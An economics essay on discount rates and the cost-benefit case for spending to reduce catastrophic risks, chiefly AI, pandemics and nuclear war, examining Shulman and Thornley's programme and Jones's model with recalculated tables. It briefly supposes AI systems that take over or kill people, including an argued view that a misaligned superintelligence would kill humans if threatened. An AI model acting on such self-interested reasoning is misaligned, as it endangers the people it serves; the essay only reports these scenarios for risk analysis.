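American agencies have recently changed their discount rates twice. In 2003, *Circular A-4*, the government's guidance on analysing regulations, set rates of 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. The 3% came from the average return on ten-year government bonds, after inflation, between 1973 and 2003. Returns later fell to about 2%, and in November 2023 the Biden administration made 2% the default. Its draft had proposed 1.7%, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

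In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by the environmental research group EDGI. Agencies therefore again use discount rates of 3% and 7%. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, also uses 7% to add up costs and savings under the order, according to its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

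Britain has moved in the other direction. The University of York (2026) reported on 5 November that the Chancellor, John Healey, had confirmed the cut in the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the autumn Budget. The Treasury will review the rate every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, but the university's announcement does not mention their decision on the separate 1.5% rate for health and life.

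| Rate | Present value of 100 due in 10 years | Present value of 100 due in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, higher rate: 7% | 51 | 26 |
| UK until autumn 2026: 3.5% | 71 | 50 |
| US lower rate, and UK now: 3% | 74 | 55 |
| US from 2023 to 2025: 2% | 82 | 67 |
| UK health and life, February 2026: 1.5% | 86 | 74 |

A benefit ten years away has a present value about 1.6 times as large at a 2% discount rate as at 7%. For a benefit a hundred years away, the ratio is about 120.

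The British health rate is an official version of the cancellation result. On the February figures, a life-saving benefit worth £1 million at today's prices and due in ten years has a present value of £862,000 at the 1.5% rate. If officials raise its money value by 2% a year and discount at 3.5%, they get £864,000. With the new 3% rate, the second method gives £907,000, so abolishing the health rate would slightly increase the present value of lives saved later, provided that officials raise their money value each year.

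Freeman and Groom also recommended a special rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance projects, whose benefits are greatest when society is in serious trouble. Their examples are preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. Mitigation looks like such a project. The rate is lower because money is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poor, so it suits the economic losses that mitigation prevents. It suits the deaths less well, because poorer people are also willing to pay less to avoid a risk of death. Discounting at 1.5% while letting the VSL rise by 2% a year would value a life saved in ten years at about 5% more than a life saved today, which would be hard to justify.

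### Catastrophe risk as part of the discount rate

Part of δ may reflect the risk of extinction rather than impatience. Stern's δ of 0.1% reflected only this risk. A new railway will bring no benefits in thirty years if humanity has died out by then, so an analyst should multiply the benefits expected in that year by the probability that humanity survives until then. If the hazard rate of extinction is h a year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−ht). This has the same form as a discount factor, so the analyst can add h to the rest of δ.

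Stern's figure no longer looks especially cautious. A 1% chance of extinction over a decade is a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year, the same as his. Shulman and Thornley put the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at about 1.85% over the next decade, or nearly 0.2% a year, although their estimate includes global catastrophes that some people might survive. Anyone who shares Stern's ethics but thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction within ten years should use a δ of about 1% a year for that decade, well within the range his critics use.

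Whether the danger then passes matters a great deal. With Stern's other values unchanged, his ratio of 4.5 for preventing a climate loss a century away falls to 1.8 if the hazard rate stays at 1% for the whole century, but only to 4.1 if the 10% risk is confined to the first decade and the rate then returns to 0.1%.

The risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors lowers the discount rate, whereas the risk of extinction raises it. Survivors would be poorer than people are now, so an extra pound would do them more good. That is why Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point for rare economic disasters. In their view, the 1% for catastrophic risk in the February guidance combines, in unstated proportions, the risk of extinction, people's ordinary risk of death and the risk that projects become obsolete. If all of it were the risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 63% chance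 of dying out within a century. They would keep the 1%, but use it to account for the fact that most public projects tend to pay off best when the economy is already doing well.

If extinction risk is part of δ, then mitigation lowers the discount rate that governments should use for everything else. Suppose it cuts the risk over the next decade from 10% to 5%. The chance of surviving the decade rises from 90% to 95%, so the expected value of any benefit that railways, schools or flood defences provide after that rises by about 5.6%.

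An analyst who has already counted the lives of present people should not add this gain in full to the benefits of mitigation, because V already includes everything those people would have enjoyed had they lived, including the railway. The gain to people not yet born is separate, and a calculation limited to present people leaves it out.

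## A cost-benefit test that counts only people alive today

American agencies routinely weigh costs against benefits when they write rules on car safety and air quality, but seldom do so for catastrophic risks. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, attributes this mainly to government procedure, not to faults in the method. At least two writers applied the method to human extinction well before Shulman and Thornley did.

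Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied a cost-benefit test to disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He divided yearly spending against a disaster by the money value of the losses it would cause, which gives the yearly probability at which spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability was much higher, he concluded that governments should spend more. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) goes through Posner's example of an asteroid two kilometres wide that kills 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, the loss is $3 quadrillion. Spending on the threat was about $4 million a year, which would equal the expected loss if the yearly probability were 1 in 750 million. The best estimate was about 1 in 250,000, or three thousand times as high.

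For an asteroid big enough to kill everyone, Posner doubled the six billion deaths to allow for future lives not lived, but valued each life at only $50,000 because the event was so improbable. This put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a fifth of the cost of the smaller disaster. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the lower value persuasive. Parson also objected that Posner compared spending with the size of a risk without asking how much of the risk additional spending would remove. If no available measure can reduce a risk, nothing should be spent on it, however terrible it is.

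According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) found that halving this century's risk from extinction-level asteroids would be worth far more than it cost. But Matheny counted the lives of all future people and saw no need to discount them, so a reader who rejected either assumption could reject the result. Shulman and Thornley's calculation does not depend on either assumption.

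### From a 17% risk to $517 billion

Shulman and Thornley begin with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk of at least one catastrophe. If that risk is constant over the century, it is about 1.85% per decade.

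Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035. Each person's risk of dying in one during the next decade is therefore at least 5/9 of the 1.85% chance that one occurs, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, so Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

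Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 3% for pandemics don't quite fit this use because they are risks of existential catastrophe. The pandemic figure is probably too low here, since a pandemic could kill 5 billion people and still leave humanity able to recover. The AI figure may be too high because it includes AI takeovers that kill few people. Neither error changes the benefit that Shulman and Thornley calculate, which depends only on how much the risk falls.

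Their proposed programme would run for ten years. Its parts would cost $319.6 billion in total, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, about one eighteenth of the total risk.

Each American's risk of death would then fall by 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At a VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, and discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. The 80% share that goes to Americans already alive is about $517 billion. The programme therefore passes the test even if we exclude people born later.

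Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, which had a main figure of $11.8 million and a top of $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the risk decreases only at the end of the decade. They leave out smaller disasters the programme might prevent. With inputs they consider more reasonable, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

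| | Cautious version | Less cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| VSL | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Present value of the benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by $400 billion cost | 1.6 | 20 |

The second benefit is about twelve times the first. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by 5, the higher VSL by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5. If we again count only the 80% of the benefit that goes to people already alive, the ratios fall to 1.3 and 16.

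Official values of life have risen since then. The US Department of Transportation adjusts its VSL every year for inflation and real incomes, and has raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. Other agencies use similar values. In 2021, the department used $11.8 million, the EPA about $12.2 million and the Department of Health and Human Services about $12.1 million. If we use $14.2 million in the cautious version and change nothing else, the benefit to Americans already alive is about $1.05 trillion. Part of the increase in the VSL since 2021 is inflation, which would have raised the programme's cost too.

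### How little the discount rate matters

Over ten years, the cautious version passes the test at any discount rate below about 12%. If only Americans already alive count, the limit is just under 10%. Both limits are above the 7% that American agencies use as their higher rate, and far above the rates that Stern and his critics debated.

The discount rate would decide the result only if the benefit came much later. Suppose the same $1.27 trillion arrived after n years. The programme breaks even when

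1.27 trillion / (1 + r)^n = 400 billion

At a discount rate of 7%, this happens after about 17 years, at 3% after 39 years, and at Stern's 1.4% after 83 years. The choice among these rates therefore does not change the verdict if the danger lies within the next 15 years.

Few people alive today will be living in 83 years, so at low discount rates, a calculation that counts only present people runs out of beneficiaries before discounting has cancelled the benefit. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* avoids this limit by counting future generations on a scale of a million years. Its main case uses a discount rate of zero, and the estimated benefits fall as the rate rises.

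### The part of the programme that concerns AI

Up to $10 billion of the $319.6 billion would go to AI safety and governance, and about $10 billion to measures against nuclear war. The rest, about 94%, would go to biological threats, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The programme as a whole could therefore pass the cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

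The case for the pandemic measures doesn't require an estimate of the risk of global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. Pandemics this severe have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to remove about a fifth of a risk that we can roughly estimate from history. The case for the AI spending, by contrast, has to rest on the risk of something that has never happened.

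That spending, however, can be justified by a much smaller cut. If a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion pays for itself with a cut of about 1 in 65,000. That is $30 per American for a fall of about 1 in 117,000 in each person's risk of death. If only Americans already alive count, the required cut is about 1 in 52,000.

Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century implies a risk of about 1% per decade. On that estimate, the $10 billion would need to remove about 1/700 of the risk to pass the test. For someone who thinks the risk is ten times smaller, it would need to remove about 1/70. If the risk of an AI catastrophe this decade were below 1 in 65,000, the spending would fail the test on these values however well the government chose its projects.

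These are averages, and a cost-benefit test should apply to each part of a budget separately. Some AI projects might do most of the good while others achieve little. Measures can also overlap. Shulman and Thornley imagine two biosecurity measures that would each halve a different part of the risk, where the second one adopted would remove only half as much risk as the first. Money added to a small field should therefore do more good than the same money added later. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022.

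### The assumed reduction in risk

Shulman and Thornley explain the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking us to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in everything we are unsure about. If, on our evidence, a Democrat has a 55% chance of winning the next presidential election, a Democrat wins in 55% of these worlds. They claim that their programme would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least one world in a thousand.

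This clarifies what the number means but is not evidence that the number is right. They call 1 in 1,000 a low bar and say a full defence would take more space than they have. Their best guess is five times higher.

The benefit is proportional to this guess, so any error in the guess changes the benefit by the same proportion. If the true reduction were 0.07 points instead of 0.1, the benefit to Americans already alive would be about $362 billion, and the cautious version would fail. Shulman and Thornley can fairly reply that their other inputs are cautious too, but the smaller ratio still leaves little room for error in the least certain input.

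Such guesses can be very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) estimates, "very roughly", that lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, a cut of 0.01 percentage points is worth about $65 billion, so the benefit of mitigation could be far more or far less than its cost.

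Spending $10 billion might not cut the risk by even 1 in 65,000. Nobody can observe a change that small in a risk like this one, and some of the money could do harm, for example by making AI systems more useful and so speeding up their development. Regulators often act on risks this small, but when they require a safer car part, they can usually count the crashes. For AI, the government would have to judge whether each project plausibly makes powerful systems safer, and it could use the cost-benefit test only to work out how sure it needs to be.

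### Can the VSL measure a catastrophe?

The VSL comes from people's choices about small risks. If we multiply it by everyone who might die in a global catastrophe, we soon get sums that nobody could pay. At $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to about $2,300 trillion, while the American economy produces about $30 trillion a year.

But the programme would offer Americans a small reduction in risk, not their survival at that price. It would lower each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, for about $1,200 per person, which is the kind of trade the VSL describes. Parson notes in his criticism of Posner that consistent models of choice give a constant value of life for all risks below a certain size, typically about 1 in 1,000.

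The method is less reliable for the less cautious version, which lowers each person's risk by about 1 in 360. Its $8.05 trillion benefit implies that the average American would give up about $24,000 today for that reduction. Many people do not have $24,000, so the benefit-cost ratio of 20 is probably too high. But the programme would fail the cost-benefit test only if the average American were unwilling to pay even $1,200.

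The VSL can also be too low for a large risk. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* points out that people would pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain or very likely death. Someone who will probably die soon has little use for the money they save by refusing to pay. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) account for limited incomes by converting deaths into an equivalent loss of wealth or consumption. They find that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. By comparison, $400 billion spread over ten years adds up to a little over 1% of one year's American output.

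The wage evidence that American agencies mainly use is also open to doubt (European agencies tend to use surveys). *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, draws on the economist Peter Dorman to argue that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. If he is right, we know less about the VSL than agencies suppose, though it could still be higher than their figures. If we count only people already alive, the cautious version fails when the VSL is below about $5.4 million.

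### Cheaper ways to value a life

Health economists often value treatments by the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. American researchers frequently cite $50,000 as the most a treatment should cost per QALY gained. This gives much lower values than the VSL. If a catastrophe would shorten the average American's life by 44 years, the loss at $50,000 per year would be $2.2 million per person.

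Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no particular ethical basis and dates from the mid-1990s. Updating it for inflation and growth would raise it above $100,000. At $100,000 per QALY, they calculate that a cut of 0.1 points ten years from now is worth about $412 billion, just above the programme's cost.

However, that figure includes people not yet born. If 80% of it goes to Americans alive today, their benefit is about $330 billion, less than the $400 billion cost but just above the $319.6 billion that Shulman and Thornley calculated before rounding up. So on this threshold, their claim about present people holds only if we drop some of their caution elsewhere.

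Governments sometimes spend as if lives were worth even less. *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, a post on an online forum, objects that governments use the VSL inconsistently and only in specific circumstances. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) estimates, for example, that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on defence against asteroids, which lowered the chance of losing its whole population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the value Jones used.

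One interpretation of the low spending is that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths it would involve. Chevalier also suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, since she cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence and 60% thought it should be the agency's highest priority. We also can't infer from low spending that it is the right amount, because by that reasoning no government could ever spend too little.

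The table shows whether mitigation would still pass at these lower values. Its figures count only Americans already alive, apply a 7% discount rate for ten years and keep the other cautious assumptions.

| Value placed on a life | Benefit of a 0.1-point cut | Result for the $400 billion programme | Cut in risk that repays $10 billion for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million, official VSL for 2025 | $1,048 billion | Passes | 1 in 105,000 |
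| $7 million, Shulman and Thornley's cautious VSL | $517 billion | Passes | 1 in 52,000 |
| $100,000 per QALY | $330 billion | Fails | 1 in 33,000 |
| $50,000 per QALY | $165 billion | Fails | 1 in 16,500 |
| $0.75 million, from asteroid spending | $55 billion | Fails | 1 in 5,500 |

UVA Darden's *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection* describes a cost-benefit model in which the value assigned to each life affected the result more than any other input. That makes sense for asteroids, because astronomers can calculate what a new telescope would find. For AI, the effect of the spending is more uncertain than the value of a life. The highest value in the table is about 19 times the lowest, while AI Impacts' estimate spans a factor of three thousand. Even at $0.75 million per life, removing 2% of the AI risk implied by Ord's estimate would be more than enough for the $10 billion to pass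 the test.

Deaths in a catastrophe might also deserve a higher value than other deaths. The EPA and the British Treasury have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. It applies less clearly to AI, since nobody knows how people would die in an AI catastrophe.

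### Whether foreigners count

The test so far counts only American lives, although most of the people at risk live elsewhere. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an earlier present-people estimate, puts the loss if everyone died tomorrow at 247 billion years of life, or 32.5 years for each of 7.6 billion people. Shulman and Thornley's figure for Americans is about 14.6 billion years, so counting everyone equally would multiply the benefit by about 17. If a government valued foreign lives by what foreigners would pay to reduce their own risk of death, the increase would be smaller, because people in poorer countries can afford less. Chevalier notes that European estimates of the VSL are about half the American ones.

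The Biden administration included harm to people abroad in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide, which is a precedent for counting foreigners. Shulman and Thornley agree that foreign lives matter morally but leave them out of the main calculation, which makes the result for the United States more conservative.

A test that counts only a country's own living citizens is harder for smaller countries to pass. Suppose a country has a fifth of America's population and a third of its VSL, roughly like Britain. If it paid for the whole programme alone, its living citizens would gain only about $34 billion in benefits, and the programme would fail the test badly. Shulman and Thornley therefore suggest that countries share the cost. A measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for America alone on the cautious values, but could be worthwhile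 for a group of countries.

Chevalier doubts that such cooperation would be easy. When one country pays for safety research, the others benefit without paying. She also fears that if America restricts its own AI development, countries with more to gain from quick growth might take greater risks. Because the AI budget is small, the difficulty of cooperating matters less for research than for restrictions. The smaller country in the example could justify spending $10 billion on its own if that cut the risk by about 1 in 3,400, but it would be better off if the United States paid first.

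## How much spending self-interest alone would justify

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a given budget passes a cost-benefit test, while Jones asks how large the budget should be. He imagines people who care only about their own lives, and looks for the point at which giving up another dollar for safety would leave them worse off.

Jones begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans stayed at home, businesses closed, and the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP. If people gave up that much because of a 0.3% risk, an AI risk at least as large might justify a similar sacrifice. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, Jones estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

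Jones accepts that the comparison is loose. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% also measures deaths that happened despite the precautions, but the value of the precautions depends on the deaths they prevented.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of income a year. The $100,000 figure assumes the whole risk is removed, so removing only part of it is worth less.

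### One person and one danger

In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and mitigation for a period of T years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or does not. If x is spending on mitigation and p(x) is the probability of extinction, the best amount to spend satisfies

u'(c) = −p'(x) × (1 − δ)^T × V

The left side is the welfare that one more dollar of consumption would bring today. On the right, −p'(x) is how much one more dollar spent on reducing the risk lowers it, and V is the welfare from life after the danger has passed. The factor (1 − δ)^T reduces V because that welfare comes T years later. People should keep spending to reduce the risk until the two sides are equal. Growth does not appear in the equation because Jones discounts welfare, not money, which has the same effect as letting the VSL rise with income.

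The condition can also be written in terms of s, the share of income that goes to mitigation:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. Jones multiplies what he considers low values for effectiveness (0.01), risk (1%) and the value of remaining life (180), and gets 1.8%.

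For a fuller answer he needs to know how the risk falls as spending rises, so he assumes a curve:

p = p₀ × (1 − a + a(1 − k)^z)

Here p₀ is the risk without mitigation, a is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and z is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Each year's worth of GDP spent removes a fraction k of the remaining avoidable risk.

In the baseline, p₀ is 1%, a and k are both 50%, the danger comes after ten years, δ is about 1% and η is 2. Spending a whole year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

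### A problem with the 15.8%

The answer of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which totals more than one and a half years of GDP, fails a simple check. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year. If spending that much cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points, it saves an expected 850,000 of 340 million Americans, at about $35 million each. Jones values a life at $10 million, or $6.8 million after allowing for aging and the ten-year wait. So even the first $30 trillion would cost far more than its benefit to Americans.

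The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption and lets ten years of spending reduce the risk, but he counts the lost consumption from only one of those years. If we count it in every year and keep his other baseline inputs, the best amount to spend is zero. The 15.8% figure would be right if the risk were 10% instead of 1%.

We made this correction ourselves, and Jones's later versions keep the original result. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give the baseline as around 16% in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the book that includes Jones's chapter.

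Jones's rough estimate of 1.8% of a single year's GDP is also a total for the whole decade, which works out to about $54 billion a year. That is still a large sum, but it depends on an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones calls plausible without deriving it from data.

### Which inputs matter

The table shows the best share of GDP to spend each year as one input changes at a time. The middle column uses Jones's equation and his 1% risk. The last column counts the cost in every year and uses a 5% risk, the lower of the median answers he cites from a survey of AI researchers. Jones published the figures in the middle column, except those for other values of δ and η, which we calculated along with the last column.

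| Change from the baseline | Jones's equation, 1% risk | Full cost counted, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| δ = 0.1% | 16.8% | 9.3% |
| δ = 1.5% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| δ = 3% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| η = 1 | 18.0% | 9.4% |
| η = 4 | 12.9% | 6.8% |
| Risk is half as large | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Risk is twice as large | 23.2% | 15.8% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 13.4% |
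| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 12.7% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 20.2% |

Raising δ from Stern's 0.1% to the 3% in Nordhaus's early model lowers the justified spending by about three percentage points in either column. The change affects only the weight given to the ten-year wait. The VSL already reflects how people discount the years after that, because it comes from their own choices.

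The empirical inputs matter much more than δ. In the last column, halving the risk reduces the best amount to spend from 8.3% of GDP to 0.6%, and cutting the avoidable share from 50% to 20% reduces it to zero. With the full cost counted, the risk must be above 2.2% to justify any spending if δ is 0.1%, and above 2.9% if δ is 3%. The minimum risk varies more with how much of the avoidable risk spending a year's GDP would remove, from 1.0% if it removes 80% to 7.3% if it removes 20%.

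Higher effectiveness can also lower the amount worth spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the avoidable risk, Jones's answer falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because further spending stops being worthwhile at a lower level.

In the last row, Jones goes beyond self-interest by adding one future generation, equal in number to people alive now. Because its members would have whole lives ahead of them, he values each life at twice an average American's remaining years, which triples the total at stake. With the full cost counted, even this modest concern for the future raises the justified spending at a 1% risk from zero to 2.7% of GDP a year.

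### When the best amount is zero

People should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less safety than it costs. Jones gives an approximate test for this. Let W be what people would pay to remove all of the avoidable risk, in years of income. They should spend nothing if

k × T × W < 1

In the baseline, W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. The left side would fall below 1 if spending could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if the risk were 0.1%. The test includes T because of the mismatch described above. Without T, the left side would be 0.3 in the baseline, because spending a year's GDP would remove only half of a risk that is worth 0.6 years of GDP to eliminate.

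Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the risk from between 0% and 2%, the avoidable share from between 0% and 100%, and the VSL from between $5 million and $15 million, and he varied the effectiveness and timing of spending. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and optimal spending was zero in only 13% of runs.

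Jones chose wide ranges for the inputs because little is known about them, and he treated every value within a range as equally likely. His percentages therefore depend on those ranges, and the 65% doesn't mean that spending 1% of GDP has a 65% chance of being worthwhile. If we count the full cost, we estimate that more than two-thirds of the runs with risks of up to 2% would give zero.

Some researchers defend the lowest risks in those ranges. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims differ from ours, would harm people. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that such a system would kill us only if we threatened its existence, and that we are unlikely to do so while it is economically valuable. Jones also counts the risk that people will use AI to kill, for example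 with an engineered virus, which Gans's argument does not cover. Gans himself wants malicious use to get more attention.

### What safety spending buys

Nobody has good evidence on how much a given sum would lower the risk. Jones's curve is based on a guess about the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, which is a poor guide to what the first few billion dollars would do. On that curve, $10 billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in 870,000. Shulman and Thornley's proposal to spend $10 billion on AI safety and governance would break even, on their cautious values, if it lowered the risk by 1 in 65,000, about thirteen times as much. Their proposal could therefore be worth funding even though the corrected model justifies no spending, if the first projects are much more effective than Jones assumes.

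In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether we can describe the spending clearly. During the pandemic, economists could see both the deaths and the cost of precautions, but it is less clear what governments would buy to reduce AI risk. Lashkari also doubts that we can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposals to reduce the risk would affect development too. For scale, he puts American AI investment at about 1% of GDP and American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%. Under Jones's baseline, the country would spend about sixteen times as much on AI safety as it was investing in AI.

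He also suggests that society might judge each policy by its worst plausible probability of catastrophe, as people often do when they distrust the odds. That would favour more spending if only the size of the risk were in doubt, but it could favour less if the worst plausible case is that the money achieves nothing. Jones's model has a single decision, while real governments could start with a modest programme and adjust it as they learned what worked.

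Experts think much of the risk is avoidable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them, comparing business as usual with a future in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. With those efforts, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI misalignment at 9%, which is 8 percentage points lower than under business as usual. This reduction of almost half is close to the 50% that Jones assumes spending could achieve. But the experts' estimates were not tied to a budget, and a catastrophic outcome need not mean extinction. It is also unclear from the survey whether larger reductions meant that a risk was easier to reduce or only that it was larger to begin with.

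More recent economic models measure how much computing power safety uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the risk of catastrophe in this period at 75% if development goes at full speed. In one of Gan's scenarios, the company does only safety research at first and then resumes development, and the risk falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

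The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers taking the extra computing power for safety from customers, without slowing development. Customers would lose 11.5% of their services during the period, and the risk would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it started lower. Gan also finds that a company should usually do more of this research early, because what it learns protects every later model.

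These reductions are far cheaper than those on Jones's curve, but they aren't evidence that he was too pessimistic. They depend on the productivity of safety research, which, as Gan writes, nobody has measured. Gan chose a value to fit the AI Futures Project's judgments. At that value, a company that put all its computing power into safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months. If productivity were much lower, a strict limit on risk could delay development by years.

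### Whether the field could use the money

Spending on AI risk research is tiny compared with the sums in Jones's model. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, puts global spending on existential risk from AI at a little over $100 million in 2024. One per cent of American GDP would be about three thousand times that. The column's figure comes from the software engineer Stephen McAleese, who estimated it from grant databases, so it would miss much of what AI companies spend on their own research. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, he counts only research aimed at the dangers of advanced AI.

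Jones also suggested a smaller figure in August 2025, when he told an audience that it was "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. He did not say what to buy with it, but he raised possibilities including slowing down to invest in safety research and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. In a January 2026 interview for Stanford's business school, he said he couldn't give an exact number but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

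Too much money at once might do harm. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* warned that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, and pointed out that many people who work on AI risk already accuse others in the field of increasing it. Jones's simulations include the possibility that spending is useless, but not that it is harmful. The risk of harm is a better argument against a sudden, large increase in spending than against steady growth, because a funder who starts smaller has time to find out which projects help.

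Donors are already giving more. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the grantmaker Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total, and Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that philanthropists could soon spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. Even a small share of that would greatly increase funding for AI safety.

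Another reply to the forum post compared AI safety with global health charities, some of which save a life for about $5,000. This comparison is a strong objection for a donor who values all lives equally and counts only present people. It has less force against Jones's argument, which is about what people would pay for their own safety.

### Who would pay

Jones's typical person both pays for mitigation and receives the benefit, but a country that pays also protects people in other countries. If the United States spent a year's GDP and lowered the risk by 0.25 percentage points, it would save about 20 million people worldwide in expectation, at a cost of $1.5 million per life. If only American lives were counted, the cost would be $35 million per life.

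Chevalier thinks Covid is a poor guide to what countries would pay to prevent extinction. People who stayed at home mostly reduced their own risk, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. No country could keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself. The same is true of asteroid defense, and she finds that Europe spends about half as much per person on it as the United States does, while most other countries spend almost nothing. There has been some cooperation, though, such as the European Space Agency's mission to study the results of NASA's asteroid deflection test.

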